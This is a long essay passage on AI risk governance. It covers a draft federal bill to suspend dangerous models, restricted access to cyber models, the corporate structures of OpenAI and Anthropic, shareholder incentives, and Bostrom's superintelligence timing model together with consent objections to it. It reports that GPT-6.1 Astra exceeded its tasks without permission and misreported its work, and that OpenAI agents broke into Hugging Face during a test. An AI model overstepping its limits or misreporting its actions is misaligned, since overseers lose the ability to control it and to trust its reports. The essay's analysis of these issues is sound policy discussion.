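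New York's legislature went further in 2025 with the first version of its RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor's later amendments removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's.

In October 2026 Politico reported on a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

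Under the procedure, independent evaluators would report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The developers may pay these evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the result. After receiving a report, the department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend it, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the Commerce Department could not do so alone.

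The threshold in the draft limits one power of the government. It does not give anyone a right to cause 50 deaths, and it would not make an attack lawful. Similarly, a rule that lets inspectors close a restaurant only when it is an imminent danger to public health does not permit the restaurant to poison a customer. Zeteo, a left-wing news outlet, is therefore mistaken to read the draft as permission for an AI model to kill up to 50 people at a time.

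However, Zeteo's complaint has something to it, because criminal law and lawsuits mostly operate after people have died. Some invented risks show what the federal government could and could not prevent under the draft:

| Risk from a model | Expected harm | Could a judge suspend the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Near-certain cyberattack next month that kills 60 people | About 60 deaths | Yes |
| The same attack, but it kills 40 people | About 40 deaths | No, unless the damage exceeds $1 billion |
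| 1 per cent chance, some time in the next ten years, of a cyberattack that kills 100,000 people | 1,000 deaths | Probably not, because it is not imminent |
| 10,000 separate cyberattacks that cost $500,000 each | $5 billion | Not if each incident counts separately, as in California |

The rights at stake are the same in the first row and the second, since each of the 40 has the same claim not to be killed as each of the 60. One can still defend a threshold as a limit on state power. Suspending a model takes it away from everyone who uses it harmlessly, and a government that could do this for a small danger might do it for a bad reason. This argument supports a high threshold for suspending a whole model, but it gives much less support to a high threshold for smaller measures, such as ordering a developer to disable one function.

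The third row is the most troubling for a model like Astra. Tests can show that a model is able to attack hospitals long before anyone can show that an attack is imminent, because imminence depends on what some unknown person is about to do with the model. The Critical level measures only capability, so a court that insisted on evidence of imminence might often have to wait until it was too late to stop the attack.

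The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the House, would also let the government halt dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wrote on X that Anthropic's draft bill was "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

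Anthropic has an interest here. US export controls forced it to halt access to two of its models from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and its draft appears to bar any agency from imposing such a suspension alone. That interest does not make requiring a judge a bad idea.

### Power over people who have no say

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards work perfectly and no criminal ever gets Astra to attack anything. The hospital's patients have suffered no harm, and their risk was tiny. They might still object that their safety depended on a decision they had no part in.

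Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) develop this objection. Like Hansson, they begin by asking who decides on a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. When one party decides and benefits while another bears the risk, the second depends on the first. Such dependence can be acceptable, as when patients depend on surgeons, but it becomes domination when the first party's power is arbitrary, meaning that it is not constrained by effective external rules that everyone involved knows.

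They take the idea of a "dominating risk imposition" from the philosophers Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm. It requires that the people at risk depend on the decision-maker, that the decision-maker has more power than they do, and that they cannot limit or control how it uses that power to expose them to risk. In their example of driverless taxis, a passenger depends on the company but is not dominated, because she chose to ride and the company is accountable to her. Other road users made no such choice, and all they can do about the taxis is rely on traffic law or campaign for a ban.

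Astra seems to fit this description better than a taxi does. Traffic law at least protects pedestrians, and California can suspend a taxi company's permit. When OpenAI decided in September that Astra was safe enough to release, it mainly applied its own rules. Its Preparedness Framework is public, which helps, but OpenAI can rewrite it.

Douglas and colleagues also argue that a developer's ethical responsibilities can keep dependence from turning into domination, and that the developer dominates people if it fails in its obligations to them. This is less convincing, because domination is usually thought to exist even when the powerful behave well. A kind king still has power over his subjects. If OpenAI dominates outsiders only when it neglects its duties, then the outsiders' complaint is about negligence, and calling it domination adds little. The company's obligations would be a real limit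 on its power only if outsiders could enforce them and didn't have to rely on its conscience.

The argument from domination supports public rules more than it supports any particular restriction. Even if OpenAI had withheld Astra from everybody, it would still have decided alone how much danger other people should face. A law that set the standard, with outside evaluators and a court, would reduce that power. The same reasoning supports giving a judge a role, as Anthropic's draft does, because officials who could suspend a model whenever they liked would have arbitrary power over its developer and users.

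### Defenders who cannot get the tool

Restricting Astra also leaves people at risk. A hospital's security officer who cannot test her own systems with it may miss a flaw that a criminal later finds with a different model. Her claim to access is stronger in one way than that of the Abigail Alliance's patients, because she wants the tool to protect other people, who have not agreed to go without it.

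According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers have made this complaint about Daybreak Blue. They say its limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who remove the guardrails from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The complaint is plausible because the earlier models refused requests under Blue access.

The tools protect people. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik, which makes network equipment. MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that these stopped attacks it had already observed. The attackers had evidently acted without access to Daybreak. This account comes from OpenAI, which has a product to promote.

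O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricted access gives defenders a useful head start. But he worries that it mostly helps companies that can afford it, while their products depend on free software maintained by unpaid volunteers. OpenAI has partly addressed this by accepting individuals as well as companies and offering defenders $1 billion in credits on its *Daybreak* page. It also says it uses some of its own computing power to find and repair flaws in free software. However, this help is voluntary, and OpenAI decides who receives it.

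Software makers need a head start because repairing software takes longer than attacking it, so giving everyone access at once would favor attackers. Suppose a model can find 100 serious flaws in the programs that hospitals use. An attacker needs a day to exploit a flaw, while the maker needs sixty days to write a repair and get hospitals to install it. If everyone receives the model on the same day, attackers have almost two months in which all 100 flaws are open. If the makers receive it six months earlier and repair 80, only 20 will still be open when attackers get it.

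In this example, if nobody gives access to a volunteer who maintains one of the programs, the six months pass without repairs and attackers then find every flaw in it. For her users, the restriction only delays the attacks that would have followed if OpenAI had released the full model at once. A restriction that relies on a head start therefore has to get the tool to the people who maintain important software, including those who cannot pay or have never heard of Daybreak.

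A company normally has no duty to sell anyone its product. But when it decides which hospitals and countries can defend themselves with the best tools, the people it turns away can make much the same complaint about arbitrary power as the people the tools might harm. Access would be less of a privilege if the company published its criteria, gave reasons for refusals and let applicants appeal to someone outside the company.

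Open-weight models also limit how long the restriction can be justified. If they match Astra within a few months, OpenAI's refusals will have protected people only for those months. That could still be worthwhile, as the example of the 100 flaws suggests. OpenAI already loosens its restrictions over time, and opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers on the day it released GPT-6 Cyber. Once criminals can download a model with the same skills, refusing those functions to a small hospital no longer protects anyone from criminals, and the hospital has the stronger claim to use them.

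## OpenAI's restructuring and what shareholders can accept

OpenAI lost sales by keeping Astra's strongest functions from most customers, and some of its investors might have preferred to take the risk. Under the argument from accepted risk, their acceptance counts as well as the users'. OpenAI and Anthropic have each adopted rules about how much weight they may give their shareholders' interests.

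### What OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit arm to raise money, and in 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's control of that arm. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, OpenAI changed the plan. In October 2025 it turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it.

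Delaware's attorney general had a say in the restructuring because state law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, so she was formally negotiating for everyone, though only Delaware voters had elected her.

Delaware Attorney General Jennings and her Californian counterpart obtained an unusual rule that directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) contains the same rule. A director deciding whether a model is safe enough to release therefore may not take into account shareholders' willingness to accept the risk.

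The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. The Foundation also appoints and can remove the company's directors through special shares, which the Foundation's board can give up.

The rule excludes shareholders' profits, but this doesn't by itself protect outsiders' rights. A director could sincerely believe that a release would benefit humanity overall while killing some people who never agreed to it. The Foundation also has its own financial interest. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, values the Foundation's stake in the company at close to $200 billion, and a director could argue that this money serves the mission too.

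Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter partly answered this in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that his committee had formally requested two delays and caused others by asking for more data. OpenAI has not said when these delays happened or why. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, and in September every Foundation director except Kolter still sat on the company's board.

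### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, a day before its developer conference, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The model sometimes went beyond its task without asking permission and misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it was also less "lazy" about difficult tasks. OpenAI apparently had to trade some of this persistence for a model that stayed within its instructions.

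The company had good commercial reasons to release it. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that OpenAI had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, which it hopes to do in 2027. By December, its revenue for the quarter was about 20 per cent below its internal target, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), partly because its newer model GPT-6.2 had attracted less interest than expected. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months.

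Shelving a flagship model under such pressure took some restraint. But it is a fairly weak test of that restraint, because caution also served OpenAI's customers. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* that businesses now provide most of the company's revenue. Few businesses want software that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes its work. A harder test would be a model that did exactly what its customers asked and endangered only third parties.

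Outsiders can check whether OpenAI is selling a model, but little else about the decision. OpenAI ran the tests itself, though the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The published accounts do not name the two evaluations or mention Kolter's committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee intervened. The rule about shareholders' profits is especially hard to verify, because a board can record safety reasons in its minutes even if something else persuaded its members.

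Withholding a model from customers also does not stop it from harming people during development. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. Such decisions matter to outsiders as much as releases do but attract far less attention.

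### Anthropic's trust and its abandoned pledge

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, says the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic has acknowledged that this legal form lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public. It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

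| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | The Foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses a majority |
| Does that body profit from the company? | Yes, through its shares | No |
| May directors weigh shareholders' profits in safety decisions? | No | Yes, against other interests |
| Can that body halt a release? | Yes, through its safety committee | Only indirectly, by changing the directors |

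OpenAI has the stricter rule, but Anthropic's overseers have less reason to want the company to make money. It is unclear how secure Anthropic's trust is. Fortune (2026) reported before the share sale that a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the agreement governing the trust is not public. If insiders can remove the trust, outsiders benefit from it only as long as insiders choose to keep it.

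Anthropic's best-known promise of restraint had the same weakness. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recalls that people at the time compared this to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the sirens. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

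Anthropic could release itself from its pledge, unlike Ulysses, whose crew refused to untie him. If the pledge had been a binding promise to the public, the public would have held a claim-right that only it could waive. But Anthropic treated the pledge as a policy it could revise.

A serious argument for the revision is that outsiders may be in more danger than before if one company pauses and a less careful rival takes the lead. But a rival's recklessness does not give a company permission to endanger people, and is a better reason for a rule that binds all developers at once. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

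### What Anthropic's new shareholders accepted

Anthropic sold its shares to the public in November 2026 for $83 each (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026) and raised a record $81 billion, according to NTV. The buyers come close to satisfying step 2 of the argument from accepted risk, because Anthropic had warned them that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" and that its efforts to reduce those risks might fail (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). It also warned that it might give up profitable opportunities for its mission (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*).

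A person who bought one share after reading these warnings accepted that she might lose $83. She can hardly complain if Anthropic delays a product for safety reasons and the share price falls. But the first warning described a risk to society, and most people did not accept that risk by buying shares.

Buying a share also gives her little control. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, ordinary shares carry 49.9 per cent of the votes on general matters, and the seven founders control the other 50.1 per cent through a special share. Public shareholders can vote, but they cannot win if the founders oppose them. The Los Angeles Times therefore exaggerates slightly when it complains that they have no voice at all.

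### Friedman, Hart and Zingales on managers' duties

The economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 essay that managers are employees of the shareholders and should run the company as the shareholders wish, which usually means making as much money as possible. In his view, a manager who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's interests require is spending other people's money on a cause they did not choose.

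Friedman thought managers must follow the basic rules of their society, in both law and ethical custom, a limit that people often leave out. With a new technology, the law may not yet forbid a reckless release. California's SB 53, for example, cannot stop one. Ethical custom is more useful here because ordinary morality already condemns risking strangers' lives for money.

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Friedman also recognised that a man who pollutes a stream forces the people downstream to exchange good water for bad. They might have agreed for a price, but the polluter didn't ask them. Friedman considered such effects a possible reason for government to intervene, so his view of managers' duties is compatible with strict regulation of AI.

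The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that shareholders care about more than money. They reply to Friedman, who thought shareholders could use their profits to support good causes themselves, that a company can often prevent harm much more cheaply than its shareholders can repair it. For example, a shareholder who worries about mass shootings may prefer that a shop stop selling high-capacity magazines rather than pay her a dividend from the sales to spend on gun control. Hart and Zingales would let shareholders vote on such policies.

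They also describe how a company with decent owners can become worse. Suppose a bidder plans to release a careful AI company's models without safeguards and offers a small premium for its shares. Each small shareholder knows that her decision will hardly affect the result, so she sells, even though she would have voted against the plan. Anthropic's founders could block some such takeovers, which is one reason to give them so many votes.

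Both theories are about whose wishes managers should follow, and neither gives shareholders power over other people's rights. A landowner may not poison her neighbour's well, and hiring a gardener to do it would not make it permissible. It would still be wrong if a million people owned the land and voted for the poison. Similarly, shareholders can release managers from a duty to earn them more money, but not from a duty owed to someone else.

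### A release with a 1 per cent chance of disaster

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to release a powerful model. The release has a 99 per cent chance of raising the company's value by 20 per cent and harming nobody, and a 1 per cent chance of destroying the company and doing $30 trillion of harm to other people. Assume, generously, that the company's assets are still worth $1 trillion after the disaster and that the victims receive all of them.

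| Outcome | Chance | Shareholders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 99% | +$200 billion | $0 |
| Disaster | 1% | −$1 trillion | −$29 trillion |
| Expected result | | +$188 billion | −$290 billion |

The shareholders have a strong reason to accept the risk, even though the two groups together would lose $102 billion on average. The release benefits shareholders on average if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 6, but it is worthwhile for everyone together only if the chance is below about 1 in 150.

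The difference comes from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose their investment but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. The rule is useful because it lets people own small parts of many companies without investigating each one. A bank that lends to a company knows about the rule and can charge more interest, but a stranger whom the company injures has no chance to negotiate.

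In 1991 the legal scholars Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making shareholders pay for the harm their companies do to such strangers, in proportion to their shares. Under that rule, someone with $10,000 in this company could lose the whole investment and owe another $290,000. Her expected return would change from a gain of $1,880 to a loss of $1,020, and she would probably vote against the release. Many shareholders could not pay such a bill, so the proposal would not fully compensate the victims. Compulsory insurance might not either, if nobody would sell it. But the calculation shows that her acceptance of the risk depends on leaving most of the loss to other people, so her acceptance is poor evidence that the risk is reasonable.

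The wider values that Hart and Zingales describe might not stop her either. Suppose she and the other shareholders care half as much about a dollar lost by a stranger as about a dollar of their own. They would then count the outsiders' expected loss as $145 billion, which still leaves them $43 billion ahead. They would refuse only if they gave strangers' losses at least 65 per cent of the weight of their own. Many kind people do not care that much about strangers, which is one reason to give strangers rights instead of relying on shareholders' sympathy.

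If better safeguards reduce the chance of disaster to 0.5 per cent, shareholders expect to gain $194 billion and outsiders expect to lose $145 billion. A government that only added up gains and losses would allow the release. The outsiders could still object that they bear a deadly risk and receive none of the profit. The shareholders could afford to pay them $145 billion in advance, but until they do, the outsiders are in the same position as Friedman's people downstream.

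### Shareholders who own the whole market or share the danger

Many people invest through index funds, which own a small part of almost every large company. If all the AI company's shareholders invested this way and together owned every other listed company, a disaster would also damage their other investments. In the original example, they would oppose the release if more than about 65 per cent of the outsiders' loss fell on companies they owned.

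The shareholders also gain less if the release succeeds. If half of the $200 billion comes from customers who leave rival AI companies, the shareholders move that half from one of their investments to another. They would then oppose the release if their other companies bore just 31 per cent of the loss.

Investors like these have a stronger interest in safety than someone who owns only the AI company, but their interest is in protecting their investments. A disaster that killed a million people in a country with no stock market might hardly affect what they own.

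Shareholders may also be among the victims. Suppose the $30 trillion represents three million deaths, valued at $10 million each and spread at random among the world's eight billion people. The release gives each person about a 1 in 270,000 chance of dying, an expected loss of $37.50 at that valuation. Anyone with more than about $200 in the company's shares would still expect to gain.

A shareholder who understands and accepts this may validly consent to her own risk. Her acceptance is also more credible than a safe shareholder's, because she is risking her life and not just her money. But a neighbour who owns no shares faces the same danger and gains nothing, and the shareholder cannot consent for him.

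Spreading the shares more widely would change what owners want. If all eight billion people owned equal parts of the company, each would expect to lose about $13 from the release, counting both their share of the profits and the risk to themselves. Nearly everyone would then have a reason to reject the release that the original shareholders were eager to accept.

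## Bostrom's argument that superintelligence is a risk worth taking

A release that risks everyone's life could still be good for people who own no shares if its success would save their lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is best known for warning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that advanced AI might destroy humanity. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that people alive today may have good reason to accept a large risk of that outcome.

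Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery, whereas other writers had compared it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may have only months to live. A bypass operation could kill him, but if it works he gains many healthy years. Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die eventually. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

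### How a 97 per cent risk can lengthen life

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without a launch, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that risk, people would live about another 1,400 years on average. He also assumes that if the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

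Call the chance of failure x. Launching then gives a person (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, and never launching gives 40, so launching is better when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This means the chance of success has to be more than 40/1,400, or about 3 per cent, so the risk has to be below about 97 per cent. At a risk of 90 per cent, for example, the average person could expect 140 years instead of 40, although nine times out of ten they would die at once.

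The general condition also allows for a change in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence, which is 1/40 in the example, and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400. The weights q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. A person whose yearly risk stays at m lives for another 1/m years on average, so the condition compares q₀/m₀, the value of life without a launch, with (1 − x) × q₁/m₁, the value of launching. If life after success were twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6 per cent. If success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, with no change in quality, the limit would be 33 per cent.

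In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong, Bostrom admitted that he had picked the figure of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily". He also wrote that it would be highly misleading to read the model as showing that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy would rise. It doesn't account for how the gains are distributed or whether people value their thousandth extra year as much as their tenth. As Bostrom points out in the paper, few people would bet their lives on a coin toss that doubled their remaining years if they won.

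### Waiting, discounting and testing

The limit of 97 per cent also depends on valuing distant years as much as near ones. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3 per cent, so that each year counts for about 3 per cent less than the one before. On his formula, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years at full value, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This change alone lowers the limit to about 44 per cent.

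Nobody has to choose between now and never, though. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model of waiting, with no discounting, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the best moment comes when the risk reaches about 19 per cent. At that point another year of research would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and each of them would have had an 81 per cent chance of surviving the launch, so the year also costs about 2 per cent.

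The table shows Bostrom's best waiting times for three starting risks, if research removes a tenth of the risk each year. Each row adds an assumption to the one above it:

| Assumptions | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after success | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
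| Each extra year adds less value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Even with all these assumptions, launching at the best time still carries an 18 to 21 per cent risk that everybody will die.

Bostrom's model predicts about three times too many deaths during a delay of a year or two. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent, which means about 200 million deaths in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Putting that rate into his formula lowers the risk at which it is best to launch from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. For long waits, 6 per cent is too low, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older.

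In Bostrom's later models, research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. He assumes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for a few months, then 25 per cent a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. This often makes it best to go "swift to harbor, slow to berth", as he puts it, by developing the system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it.

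The last model adds safety tests. Developers do not know whether the system's true risk is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or one of five values in between. They run a test each time research removes another fifth of the risk, and the system's chance of failing equals its chance of killing everyone. The best policy is to launch sooner after passes and later after failures. Testing can make the launch riskier. In one scenario it brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4 per cent to 16.9, because developers stop waiting after good results. The tests are also weak, because a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five.

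Bostrom does not claim that any of this settles policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work to less careful developers or turning into a permanent ban.

### Nine years left or sixty

An average life expectancy can rise while many people's own prospects get worse. Suppose that success would give everyone 60 more years. A person with 9 years left gains if (1 − x) × 60 is more than 9, which is true at any risk below 85 per cent. Other people have much more to lose:

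| Years left without a launch | Gains if the risk is below | Expected years at a 35% risk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 85% | 39 | +30 |
| 40 | 33% | 39 | −1 |
| 60 | Never gains | 39 | −21 |

If each group made up a third of the population, a launch at a 35 per cent risk would raise average life expectancy by almost three years but make two out of three people worse off.

John Rawls and Nozick both objected that this kind of addition treats a society as if it were one big person, ignoring what philosophers call the separateness of persons. A patient who risks his last nine years for a chance of sixty may lose, but the chance is his own. A young woman with sixty years left gets nothing in return for her risk except the knowledge that somebody else may live longer. The surgery comparison leaves out this difference between people because an operation has only one patient.

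Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He concludes that prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, favours launching sooner still. But a much later launch would be best if years after about seventy added little to a life, because the old would then have little to gain and the young could lose most of what matters. Bostrom rejects that assumption, since he thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

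He may be right about the cup, but prioritarianism doesn't answer the objection. It changes how many of the young woman's years the old man's extra year is worth, but it still lets his gain offset her loss.

The conflict is smaller if success would give everyone 1,400 years of life. The young woman would then gain from a launch at any risk below about 96 per cent, so she and the old man could agree that launching now is better than never launching. But no launch date would suit them both. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, Bostrom's formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk is 51 per cent for him and 13 per cent for her. The risk takes about 13 years to fall from the first level to the second, and there is roughly a 3 in 4 chance that he will have died by then.

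A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* described a more disturbing case, in which everyone's prospects improve. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. Each person's expected remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42, so under the simple model this launch is better than none. Bostrom invites this comparison in a footnote, where he lets the risk figure stand for the share of humanity that dies. Anyone who judges a risk only by each person's prospects beforehand, as ex ante contractualists do, needs another reason to reject the launch.

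### Testing the surgery comparison

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent," which a surgeon needs before anything else. He calls the omission shockingly elitist.

He is right that Bostrom never asks in the paper whether anybody has to agree before a launch, though Bostrom examines at length what would be good for people and notes that their stated preferences may differ from their interests. When another critic made a similar complaint about *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that the patient "presumably gets to make the final decision", and that an analysis can inform the decision no matter who makes it. That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, and it makes the charge of elitism look too harsh. But he added that the people and institutions that settle the matter will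 probably not be the most legitimate ones. In that case the comparison with surgery fails on its most important point, the patient's consent. If a patient refuses an operation that has a 20 per cent chance of killing him, performing it is a serious crime, even though the same operation can be ordinary medicine when he agrees to it.

The comparison also fails because a failed operation kills only the patient, while superintelligence could kill everyone. A closer medical equivalent would be a drug that either cures a whole town or kills everyone in it. A dying resident has as strong a claim to take that drug herself as the members of the Abigail Alliance had to take theirs, but she has no claim to put it in the town's water supply.

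Bostrom considers the possibility that medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, although several LessWrong commenters thought he neglected it. In one of his scenarios with a starting risk of 80 per cent, the best pause lengthens from about six years to 18 if the yearly risk of death falls to 1/1,400 before the launch. But he gives no probability for such a medical breakthrough, even though it would weaken the case for hurrying more than most of the things he does estimate.

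### What people would agree to

Someone who wants to launch a superintelligence could argue that people would agree if they understood the numbers. This appeals to hypothetical consent, and an example from Dworkin shows why such an appeal is weak. Suppose a man doesn't know on Monday what his painting is worth and would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody can force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday. He never did agree, so he still has the right to refuse.

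The painting is a fair comparison even though the man would have agreed only out of ignorance, because the buyer would need his actual consent even if he were better informed. If an expert could prove that selling for $10,000 was in the man's interest, and that he would see this after an hour's thought, the buyer would still have to wait for him to think and say yes.

Surgeons may nevertheless operate on an unconscious patient if nobody can ask him for consent, waiting until somebody can would endanger his life or health, and there is no sign that he would object. The third condition is strict. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), an Ontario doctor had given blood to an unconscious woman after a road accident, although she carried a card saying that as a Jehovah's Witness she refused transfusions. The doctor may well have saved her life, but the court held him liable for battery because she had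 refused, regardless of what most patients would have wanted.

Superintelligence meets none of the three conditions for most people. They are awake and could be asked. Asking them need not cause any delay, since the system doesn't exist yet. And some people have already publicly refused. Small children cannot answer for themselves, but that is a reason for their parents, rather than a company, to decide for them, as parents do about operations.

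It is also unclear what risk people would accept. Häggström imagines asking an average person what chance of being killed in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He doubts they would accept even 1 per cent, and expects them to dismiss the question as absurd. This is a guess, but Bostrom's calculation gives no reason to think it wrong, because it measures how long and how well people live and mostly ignores what else they want. Some want their grandchildren to inherit a world they recognise. Others have religious objections to living for centuries. Overriding these wishes to give people longer lives would be hard paternalism, with Bostrom choosing the risk they must take.

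Hypothetical consent is more useful for ruling launches out than for permitting them. If well-informed people who cared only about their own survival would refuse a gamble, nobody can defend imposing it on them for their own good. Bostrom's numbers rule out a launch at a risk of 50 per cent, for example, if the discount rate is 3 per cent, quality of life wouldn't improve and there is no prospect of safety progress. But nobody can treat the numbers as permission to launch at 20 per cent. Häggström insisted on informed consent in a 2025 paper, and in his reply to Bostrom he asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't demand unanimity because he thinks that would amount to a ban.

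### Deaths caused by waiting

Bostrom's argument suggests a good answer, though he does not put it in terms of consent. He insists that the world without superintelligence is not safe. If so, nobody has consented to the deaths caused by delay either. An 80-year-old with heart failure might be desperate for a launch. If governments forbid it, she will probably die, and they will not have asked her. Flanigan made the same point about drug regulation, but delaying superintelligence affects everyone who dies in the meantime, currently 62 million people a year.

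The usual reply is that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning. He may drive past one other person who will die without his help, but he may not run over someone trapped on the road to reach the five in time. One person dies and five are saved in both cases, but the driver kills someone only in the second. Similarly, a developer whose system wiped out humanity would have killed people, whereas a government that delayed the system would let people die of diseases it had not caused.

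Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* disagreed about whether a ban harms the people whose cures it delays. One argued that a delayed cure is only a missed benefit, since a cancer patient can sue a factory whose pollution made her ill but not a scientist who retired a year before he would have found the cure. Another replied that a ban is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head during an operation, which everyone would agree harms the patient.

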